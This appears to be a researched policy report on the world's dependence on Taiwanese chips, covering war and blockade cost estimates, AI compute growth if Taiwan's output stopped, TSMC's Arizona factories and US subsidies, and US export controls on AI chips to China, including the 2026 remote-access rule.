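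The damage depends heavily on how well manufacturers can cope without the right chip. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that chips are not like oil, because a company that changes chips must also rework its software and get the product certified again. Bloomberg Economics calculates that a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely. But in the 2021 shortage, some carmakers left out features such as heated seats and put the chips they had into their most profitable models. Their losses were less than proportional to the chip shortage, though a blockade would cut off far more chips.

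The one-year assumption probably makes the totals too high. Bloomberg Economics chose it for convenience and thinks a few months is plausible for a war, and that a blockade would end much sooner than a year. But its model leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and may understate a crash in AI shares. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reports Bloomberg's earlier estimate for a war, $10 trillion, which is almost the same as the new one. TSMC's top 20 customers were then worth about $7.4 trillion combined. The top 10 alone are now worth $14 trillion, so investors have far more to lose than they did then.

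### The briefings to chip executives

American officials secretly warned chip industry leaders of these risks years before the public heard of the warnings. Mickle reports that in autumn 2021 the White House called in chief executives, including Intel's Pat Gelsinger, for a classified briefing on how a blockade or invasion could stop chip production. The executives were skeptical. They had read much of the information in the press, and they doubted that Xi Jinping would damage his own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told executives that the invasion showed countries would seize territory even at a high economic cost. The industry then commissioned the McKinsey report.

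In July 2023, the directors of the CIA and national intelligence briefed Tim Cook of Apple, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm. They said China's military spending suggested it might move on Taiwan in 2027. Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open", but people close to the industry told Mickle that the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips.

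The 2027 date came from an American assessment that Xi wanted his army to be ready by then, not that he had decided to attack, and many defense planners doubted that he could move so soon. The companies also had a commercial reason to wait. American chips cost over 25 percent more, so a company that bought them would be at a disadvantage every year that no crisis came. If a crisis did come, a company that had waited would be in the same trouble as its rivals. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle that executives reasoned this way. A better briefing would not have changed their reasoning, because the wider economy would bear most of the cost of a stoppage.

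### What would happen to AI computing

A car factory needs new chips every day, but a data center keeps working with the ones it has. A stoppage in Taiwan would therefore mainly affect the growth of AI computing. Let S be the world's stock of AI computing power, g the factor by which it would normally grow in a year, and s the share of new chips that comes from Taiwan. After a year without Taiwanese chips, the stock would be:

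S × (1 + (1 − s) × (g − 1))

Here g − 1 is a normal year's additions as a multiple of the stock, and 1 − s is the fraction of those additions that still arrives. If g is 3 and s is 0.9, the stock grows to 1.2S instead of 3S.

Current estimates imply even less growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The stock had tripled that year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. The main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Huawei, which US export controls bar from using TSMC, shipped 132,000 of these, or about 3 percent. The other designers all rely on TSMC. Its Arizona plant makes some of their chips, but in early 2026 these still went to Taiwan for packaging.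 So s is about 0.97, and if Taiwan's factories stopped, the stock would grow from 20 million to 21.2 million H100-equivalents in a year instead of to 60 million.

Nearly all of the extra 1.2 million would be Huawei chips, mostly for Chinese customers, so growth elsewhere would almost stop. Huawei could not catch up quickly because it is short of HBM. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

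These inputs are rough. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the database leaves out smaller designers. Even if twice as many chips came from outside Taiwan, the stock would reach only 22.4 million. The calculation also ignores wear. If 6 percent of the chips failed during the year, the total would not grow.

For a shorter stoppage, s is multiplied by the fraction of the year that Taiwan is out of production. The table assumes deliveries normally arrive at an even pace.

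| Production lost | Example | Stock after a year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal year | 3.0 |
| Two weeks | Strong earthquake | 2.9 |
| Three months | Short blockade | 2.5 |
| Six months | Blockade and slow restart | 2.0 |
| Twelve months | Long blockade, capture or destruction | 1.06 |

AI companies could still add some computing power after new chips stopped arriving. About 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were probably not yet running at the end of 2025, so the capacity in use could still have grown by a quarter as operators installed chips they had already received. The leading developers could also take over capacity from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's running AI compute. Renting all the rest, which is unrealistic, would give them roughly three to five times as much. OpenAI has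 been growing its compute about fourfold a year, so even that would cover little more than a year of growth at the same pace. Prices would rise steeply, and smaller companies, universities and countries without their own clusters would lose access first.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison popularized this idea as the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in 2021. According to this idea, China will not attack because it would lose chips it needs, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it also depends on them.

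The economic estimates support the claim about China. Bloomberg Economics estimates that China would lose 8.9 percent of GDP in a blockade and 11 percent in a war, more than the United States would lose in either case. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics & Peace, describes a conflict as untenable even for China.

However, chips do not seem central to Beijing's aims. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC opened in 1987, and its 2022 white paper on Taiwan justifies unification by history and national rejuvenation. Bloomberg Economics thinks war would most likely start because Beijing believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. This is a good reason to doubt that China would invade just to seize TSMC. It is a weaker objection to the shield, because the prospect of heavy losses can deter a government whatever its motive. But leaders who believe they are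 about to lose Taiwan forever may accept losses that would otherwise deter them.

Some Chinese commentators have treated the factories as something to capture. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. In February 2025 the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office instead accused Taiwan's ruling party of giving TSMC away to the United States to win support for independence.

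American export controls may also weaken the shield. Lawfare argues that China has less reason to protect Taiwan's factories now that Washington has cut off much of its access to their best chips. Stratechery argues that if only the United States had AI powerful enough for military dominance, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC with missiles, without invading. It therefore favors letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC. This might give Beijing more to lose, but it would also give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it. The missile threat is also hypothetical while no country has such a lead.

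The claim about the United States is also doubtful. Washington sent an aircraft carrier through the Taiwan Strait in 1996, when TSMC was much smaller, so American support does not rest on chips alone. American dependence on Taiwan's chips has also not produced a firm promise to defend the island. President Trump says Taiwan "stole our chip industry", a claim that a columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) rejects. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing in the United States, but Taiwan's government has called a shift on that scale impossible. The Stimson Center reports that this pressure has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, though it argues that joint investment in AI could tie the two countries more closely.

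Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* recommends subsidizing a modest amount of American capacity as insurance against a blockade, an attack or a natural disaster. That much capacity would not end American dependence on Taiwan. If a fifth of new AI chips were made and packaged elsewhere, a year without Taiwan's output would still leave the world with 1.4S instead of 3S. At 40 percent, it would have 1.8S. The United States would therefore still have a strong interest in Taiwan's factories for as long as AI companies wanted their computing power to grow at anything like its present rate.

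## Building chip factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan

Since 2020, the United States, Japan and several European countries have spent heavily to bring chip factories home. The most advanced so far is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. By December 2026 it was making AI processors in volume, but TSMC had no packaging plant there to join them to their memory. A factory abroad protects the supply of AI chips only if packaging and memory production can also continue without Taiwan.

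### Getting a new factory to work

A factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, C.C. Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It announced the second in December 2022 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, which NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026) describes as slightly ahead of plan. Both timelines run about four and a half years from announcement to volume production.

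Transferring the process takes much of that time. A leading-edge chip needs hundreds of production steps, each with its own settings, and two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently in different buildings. Engineers run test wafers, trace the defects and adjust the settings until the new plant matches the old one. TSMC sent American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more to learn this work and brought experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona.

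They are trying to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model gives it as:

yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of serious defects per square centimeter. When D is 0.1, the yield is 90 percent for a phone chip of 1 square centimeter and 45 percent for an AI processor of 8 square centimeters. If a new plant has twice as many defects, the phone chip's yield falls to 82 percent and the AI processor's to 20 percent. Nvidia can salvage some flawed processors by switching off the faulty parts, but an inexperienced plant still reduces yield most for large AI chips.

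Suppliers have to move too. When Yeh Chun-hsien, head of Taiwan's National Development Council, visited the Arizona site in May, TSMC told him it was worried about water, power, labor and visas and hoped Taiwanese chemical and equipment makers would follow it to America, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). The profit of TSMC's Arizona subsidiary fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). The cause may have been a power failure at a gas supplier that ruined several thousand wafers. MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026) attributes this plausible but unconfirmed explanation to unnamed industry sources.

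### What American production costs

The New York Times investigation described earlier put the extra cost at over 25 percent, while AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that her company paid 5 to 20 percent more for chips from Arizona. Since the processor makes up about 14 percent of the component cost of an AI chip, even a 25 percent premium would raise the total by about 3.5 percent. Companies that cannot get enough AI chips at any price would hardly notice the increase. The cost objection is much stronger for cheap chips, whose buyers compare prices closely.

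TSMC pays part of the difference itself. It expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points later. Its revenue was $122 billion in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and it forecasts 44 percent growth in 2026. At that level of revenue, 2 points is about $3.5 billion a year. This includes Japan, and some of it is the ordinary expense of starting up a new plant. TSMC can afford it because its gross margin is about 66 percent. Its Arizona subsidiary made a profit of $514 million in 2025, though it was not yet paying to run its second factory.

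### Grants, shares and tariffs

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and related plants in the United States. In November 2024, the Biden administration completed TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The act also created a tax credit of 25 percent of eligible investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. At the time of the award, TSMC planned to invest $65 billion. If all of that had qualified at the original rate, the credit would have been worth about $16 billion, more than twice the grant.

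In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, the largest American company that makes its own advanced chips. It paid $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. The government had already promised Intel nearly all of this money, but the deal released it sooner and dropped the construction milestones that Intel had been required to meet. The government can also buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, so the deal does more to keep Intel in control of its existing factories than to get new ones built.

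President Trump's semiconductor tariff proclamation of January 14, 2026, imposed a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. It exempted chips for American data centers, research and several other domestic uses. The duty therefore fell mainly on chips passing through the United States to other countries, such as Nvidia's H200s for China, and gave companies almost no reason to build an American factory. In the proclamation, Trump also warned of broader tariffs later, with relief for companies that invest in the United States.

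The trade agreement with Taiwan, announced a day later, gave that warning some practical value. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and offered temporary import allowances to companies building American chip plants (Invezz, 2026). A company may import 2.5 times its new plant's planned capacity free of any chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. For a factory planned to make 20,000 wafers a month, that is the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterward. These allowances are worth little unless the United States imposes a broad chip tariff.

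| Instrument | What it paid or required | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | $39 billion in all, with up to $6.6 billion for TSMC | One TSMC factory in production and a second installing machines |
| CHIPS Act tax credit | 25 percent of eligible investment, later 35 percent | Help for the same factories |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion for about 10 percent | Intel still owns its factories |
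| Tariff proclamation | 25 percent duty with wide exemptions | No factory that clearly resulted from it |
| US-Taiwan agreement | At least $250 billion of investment and as much in credit guarantees | TSMC's pledge of another $100 billion in July |

It is hard to tell how much each instrument achieved. TSMC chose Arizona two years before the CHIPS Act, although it had asked for federal support from the start. In March 2025 it pledged $100 billion without a new grant, while Trump was threatening tariffs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick counted that pledge toward the $250 billion in the agreement, so not all of the $250 billion is new. TSMC says it builds abroad because its customers want it to and governments help. Local help matters too. TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax reduction would decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion factory there, according to The Korea Times'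 *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

### TSMC Arizona in late 2026

The first Arizona factory uses TSMC's N4 process, an improved version of its 5-nanometer technology. The site produced its first Blackwell wafer for Nvidia in October 2025. At a ceremony on December 4, 2026, Lisa Su said AMD had shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona, and Tim Cook expected more than 100 million Arizona-made chips for Apple products in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

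TSMC does not publish the factory's monthly output, but it planned for 20,000 wafers a month when it announced the project. Trading Center warns against estimating production from customers' figures, because chips differ in size and yield, but the figures allow a rough check. If a wafer gives 500 working phone processors, Apple's 100 million chips a year would need about 17,000 wafers a month, which is most of the planned capacity. Either the factory now makes more than 20,000 wafers a month, or many of Apple's chips are small ones for products such as watches.

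The other buildings are at very different stages:

| Part of the site | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3-nanometer | Installing machines, with production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2-nanometer and A16 | Under construction, with production due between 2028 and 2030 |
| Fifth phase | Not yet announced | Groundbreaking on December 4 |
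| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Not in production |

TSMC plans ten factories, two packaging plants and a research center in Arizona, at a total cost of $265 billion. Trump put the cost at $365 billion at the ceremony, but the company confirmed the lower figure and has no timeline for spending it, according to Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. When analysts asked for a schedule on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it would depend on the market and customer demand. Any plan for a crisis before 2028 should therefore count only the first two factories.

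TSMC's Arizona factories also lag behind its Taiwanese ones in technology. TSMC has made 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan since late 2022, almost five years before they are due in Arizona. It began making 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan in late 2025, and the third Arizona factory could start making them in 2028 at the earliest, according to 周佳蓉's *台積電法說四大焦點* (2026). Nvidia's Rubin chips need the 3-nanometer process, so for most of 2027 Arizona will be able to make Nvidia's previous generation of chips but not its current one.

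Taiwanese policy explains part of the lag. Taiwan's government must approve large foreign investments by its chipmakers, and in late 2025 officials described their rule as "N-2", meaning that a plant abroad should be two generations behind the best one at home. Arizona's N4 production fits the rule. The third factory's 2-nanometer production may not, because it would be only one generation behind once TSMC starts A14 production in Taiwan, which is planned for 2028. Whether it fits would depend largely on how officials count generations. The lag would probably exist even without the rule, because TSMC starts each new process near its research engineers in Taiwan so that they can fix problems quickly.

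Many Taiwanese object that moving production away makes the island less safe by weakening the silicon shield. According to the Stimson Center, the US aims to meet 40 percent of its demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. That goal looks out of reach, since a third factory is due in 2028 at the earliest. Wei said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. Most of the newest production would still be in Taiwan, so for the next several years the objection is more about American intentions than actual capacity.

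Packaging is the more urgent problem because AI processors made in Arizona have had to go back to Taiwan for it, so a blockade of Taiwan would cut off even American-made AI chips. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant in Arizona, and MForum.ru's industry sources do not expect mass production there before 2028. Amkor, an American packaging company that has agreed to work with TSMC, is building a plant nearby and also plans to start production in 2028. Packaging plants are simpler to build than chip factories, so governments could have avoided much of this gap by supporting both at once.

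### Intel, Samsung, Japan and Europe

In 2025, Intel began making chips, mainly its own processors, in Arizona on its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2-nanometer technology. It has postponed its large site in Ohio until at least 2030. Samsung won up to $4.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants for a factory in Taylor, Texas, but delayed it for lack of customers until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that several American companies were talking to both Intel and Samsung. Elon Musk plans a chip complex in Texas called Terafab. TSMC is discussing a role there but insists on running any plant itself, while Musk says "we will build and run the fab", according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*.

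TSMC's first Japanese factory, in Kumamoto, has made older chips since late 2024. A second, due in 2028, will use the 3-nanometer process and so could make AI processors. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state support, aims to make 2-nanometer chips from 2027 but has never produced chips in volume. TSMC's factory in Dresden, Germany, will make chips for cars and industrial machines, and Intel canceled a more advanced German project in 2025. Europe will therefore have no leading-edge foundry of its own for AI chips this decade, even though every foundry depends on lithography machines made in Europe.

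### Does TSMC build too little?

Stratechery argues that TSMC has good reasons to build less than its customers want. Most of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, and these costs continue even if orders stop. When TSMC builds too little, its customers bear most of the loss because they have to turn away business. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024 while demand for AI was rising rapidly. Stratechery concludes that only serious competition from Intel or Samsung would change this, and that such competition would also do more than warnings about China to spread production geographically.

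TSMC has since raised its spending plan for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about twice what it spent in 2024. Wei defends the earlier caution. He says that each customer reports its own needs honestly but the total is too high, so TSMC checks the progress of data centers before it commits money. In October he still said that demand far exceeded what TSMC could supply. Stratechery's account of the incentives therefore holds up, though TSMC has responded to the shortage faster than Stratechery expected.

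Spending more on chip production does not necessarily reduce the risk of relying on Taiwan. TSMC is building nearly 20 factories and packaging plants, 13 of them in Taiwan and five or six abroad. If a government simply pressed the company to expand faster, the supply could grow but remain just as exposed. Packaging by rivals looks more promising. Intel already has packaging plants outside Taiwan, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed its EMIB technology, which connects chips through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Wei said in July that TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

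### Could the United States supply a million AI chips without Taiwan?

Pledges and counts of factories do not measure security well. A better test is how many complete AI chips a country could make in a year if nothing came from Taiwan. The smallest of three numbers gives the answer:

chips per year = min(processors, packages, memory sets)

A target of a million Nvidia B300s a year would equal about 2.5 million H100s, or about seven weeks of the world's AI chip deliveries at the rate of late 2025. Each B300 has two large processor dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. If a wafer gives 40 usable dies, the target requires about 4,200 wafers a month. If a packaging wafer gives 15 finished units, packaging requires about 5,600 wafers a month. Each B300 also needs eight stacks of HBM.

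| Step | Needed for a million B300s a year | Available without Taiwan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 4,200 wafers a month | Yes, from about a fifth of the first Arizona factory's planned capacity |
| Packaging | 5,600 wafers a month | No plant ready at this scale for the B300's design |
| Memory | 8 million stacks | Yes, from South Korea, but not from the United States |

The United States therefore fails the test at packaging, and its output of B300s would be close to zero for perhaps the first year. Nvidia could redesign the chip for Intel's or another firm's packaging, but it would have to test the redesigned chip before selling it. If the new Arizona packaging plants open on time, the United States and South Korea together could probably pass in 2028 or 2029, but the United States alone would take longer. Micron expects its new Idaho factory to produce its first memory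 wafers in 2027, and SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028.

Even if the Arizona factory passed a review on paper, it might still rely on Taiwan for spare parts, chemicals or engineers who solve problems remotely, and only TSMC knows how much. The US government could make part of its support conditional on a trial in which the site runs for three months without any shipment or help from Taiwan. The trial would inconvenience TSMC, but it would reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a list of direct suppliers.

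### Stockpiling as the faster alternative

A stockpile can be ready in months. Huawei bought large numbers of TSMC chips before an American rule cut off its supply in September 2020, and it kept selling phones with them until about 2022. Stockpiling AI chips is harder because the market is so large. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents in a year, a reserve equal to six months of deliveries would be 20 million. At an assumed $15,000 each, that reserve would cost $300 billion, more than TSMC's whole Arizona plan. The chips would also lose value in storage as better ones came out, and storing them during a shortage would keep them from AI companies that could use them.

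A government could afford a reserve of chips for its essential work, since a hundred thousand H100-equivalents would cost about $1.5 billion on the same assumption. The government might not need a reserve, because existing data centers would keep most of their capacity after a stoppage and it could arrange priority use of them in advance.

The cheapest useful reserve is probably unpackaged dies, which keep for years in dry storage. A million B300s need about 50,000 processor wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, those wafers would cost $1 billion, while a million finished chips would cost nearly $40 billion. The dies would be useless without memory and a packaging plant outside Taiwan. But once such a plant existed, the reserve could supply it with dies for a year while foundries elsewhere increased their output.

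## Keeping AI chips and computing power from rival states

Factories at home protect a country's supply of chips, while export controls try to keep chips from its rivals. The United States can restrict chip exports more effectively than any other country because American companies design most AI chips and every leading-edge factory uses American machines or software. Since 2022 it has used that power mainly against China. Chinese companies have responded by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and buying weaker versions that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

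### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first decides which chips are powerful enough to matter. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that speed by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, where the chip is half as fast. Under the thresholds BIS set in October 2023, the strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip's performance density, roughly its TPP per square millimeter, reaches 5.92, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The density test keeps designers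 from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each score below 4,800.

BIS then decides where a chip may go. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The controls also apply to these countries' companies abroad, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. BIS had put this in doubt by backing away from an earlier rule, but confirmed it on May 31, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over chips that never enter the United States if American technology helped to make them. This lets it control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia.

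An exporter must also find out who the buyer is and how it will use the chips. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, including Huawei, that can't receive most American technology without a license. Officials review license applications either case by case or with a presumption of denial, which usually amounts to a ban. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine a company twice the value of an illegal sale. In 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million.

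### From the A100 ban to the H200 license

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), recounts that the first controls, of October 7, 2022, covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The chip controls applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS removed the connection speed criterion, and Nvidia designed the H20. It has far less processing power but plenty of fast memory, which makes it poor for training large models but quite good for running them.

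| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | Barred since October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Legal until the October 2023 rules |
| H20 | About 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then by license |
| H200 | About 15,800 | By license, case by case, since January 2026 |

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate access to AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on sales to China. A typical capped country could import about 50,000 H100s over three years without special permission. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chipmakers and several friendly governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump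 administration said it would not enforce the rule.

US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July officials promised to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

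In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Under the policy, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that American customers will not face shortages, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government takes a share of each sale through the 25 percent duty described earlier.

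Permission did not quickly lead to deliveries. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly turned H200s away. At the end of February Nvidia said it had earned no revenue from the chips in China and did not know whether Beijing would let them in. Chinese policy was therefore at least as much of an early obstacle as American policy.

Many members of Congress thought the president had given away too much. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. The supply condition in the H200 rule serves part of the same purpose, though the administration can waive or rewrite it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip sales to China, as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign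 Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, but it still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president, whose own policy it would restrict. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, lapses.

### The limit on rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy H100 chips could usually rent computing time on them. As BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this growth to data centers that sold computing power to Chinese customers. The 2023 rules covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not mention renting.

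The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced AI chips with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the statement as a sign that the government was divided.

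The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A volume is significant above 12 million aggregate TPP, according to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). In H100s, that comes to:

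12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a rounder figure of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. About 300 of Nvidia's newer B300s would reach the limit, based on their 8-bit speed.

758 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model. Even at the generous peak speed used earlier, they would need more than five years to train Grok 4. They could, however, repeat the training run for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was among the best open models at the end of 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. The limit should therefore prevent Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips, but it leaves room for research, smaller models and a modest service for customers.

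An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips across its own buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers count as one if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them because the chips would have to exchange data over slow public connections. It could fairly easily run copies of a finished model on all of them, so the rule restricts training more effectively than inference.

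The control also applies to chips that were sold long ago. If a data center in Thailand starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, the data center's owner or operator needs a license even if the original purchase was legal. Data centers that were already above the limit on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer. The threat should work on large operators, which need a steady supply of new chips, but less well on operators that already have all the chips they want.

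Exporters must investigate their customers' customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Lawyers differ on what happens when a data center refuses to answer. Legal 500 and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) say the rule presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, while National Law Review (2026) calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. In either case, a careful exporter would stop the sale. Holland & Knight adds that the license requirement can apply when a customer from another country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

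BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. The operator must report the use to BIS, and the computing must serve only that purpose. The exemption helps Chinese social media and shopping companies, but its limits will be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models, and BIS will mostly have to rely on what operators report.

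### Added countries and chip designers

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license regardless of the customer, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. According to Legal 500, about 45 countries now have such a requirement, up from about 40. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in the five new countries if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, chips and quantities. An American cloud company can therefore keep stocking its data centers in Malaysia without this license, but the limit on renting to Chinese customers still applies. The Commerce Department has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their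 chip imports and power use.

Most chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates, which has its own chip agreement with Washington, need a license, but none is necessary if the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved companies. Holland & Knight and Legal 500 agree on these terms, but Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the destinations with a new license requirement, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the favorable treatment that the country received in July 2026. Legal 500 adds that officials review other applications with a presumption of approval. That makes the UAE better off than Malaysia, whose applications get only case-by-case review. BIS also does not name the UAE among the five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion.

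The duties on foundries address a different way of obtaining chips, ordering them under another company's name. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made matching processors for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later put the number of dies that reached Huawei at more than 2 million. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each.

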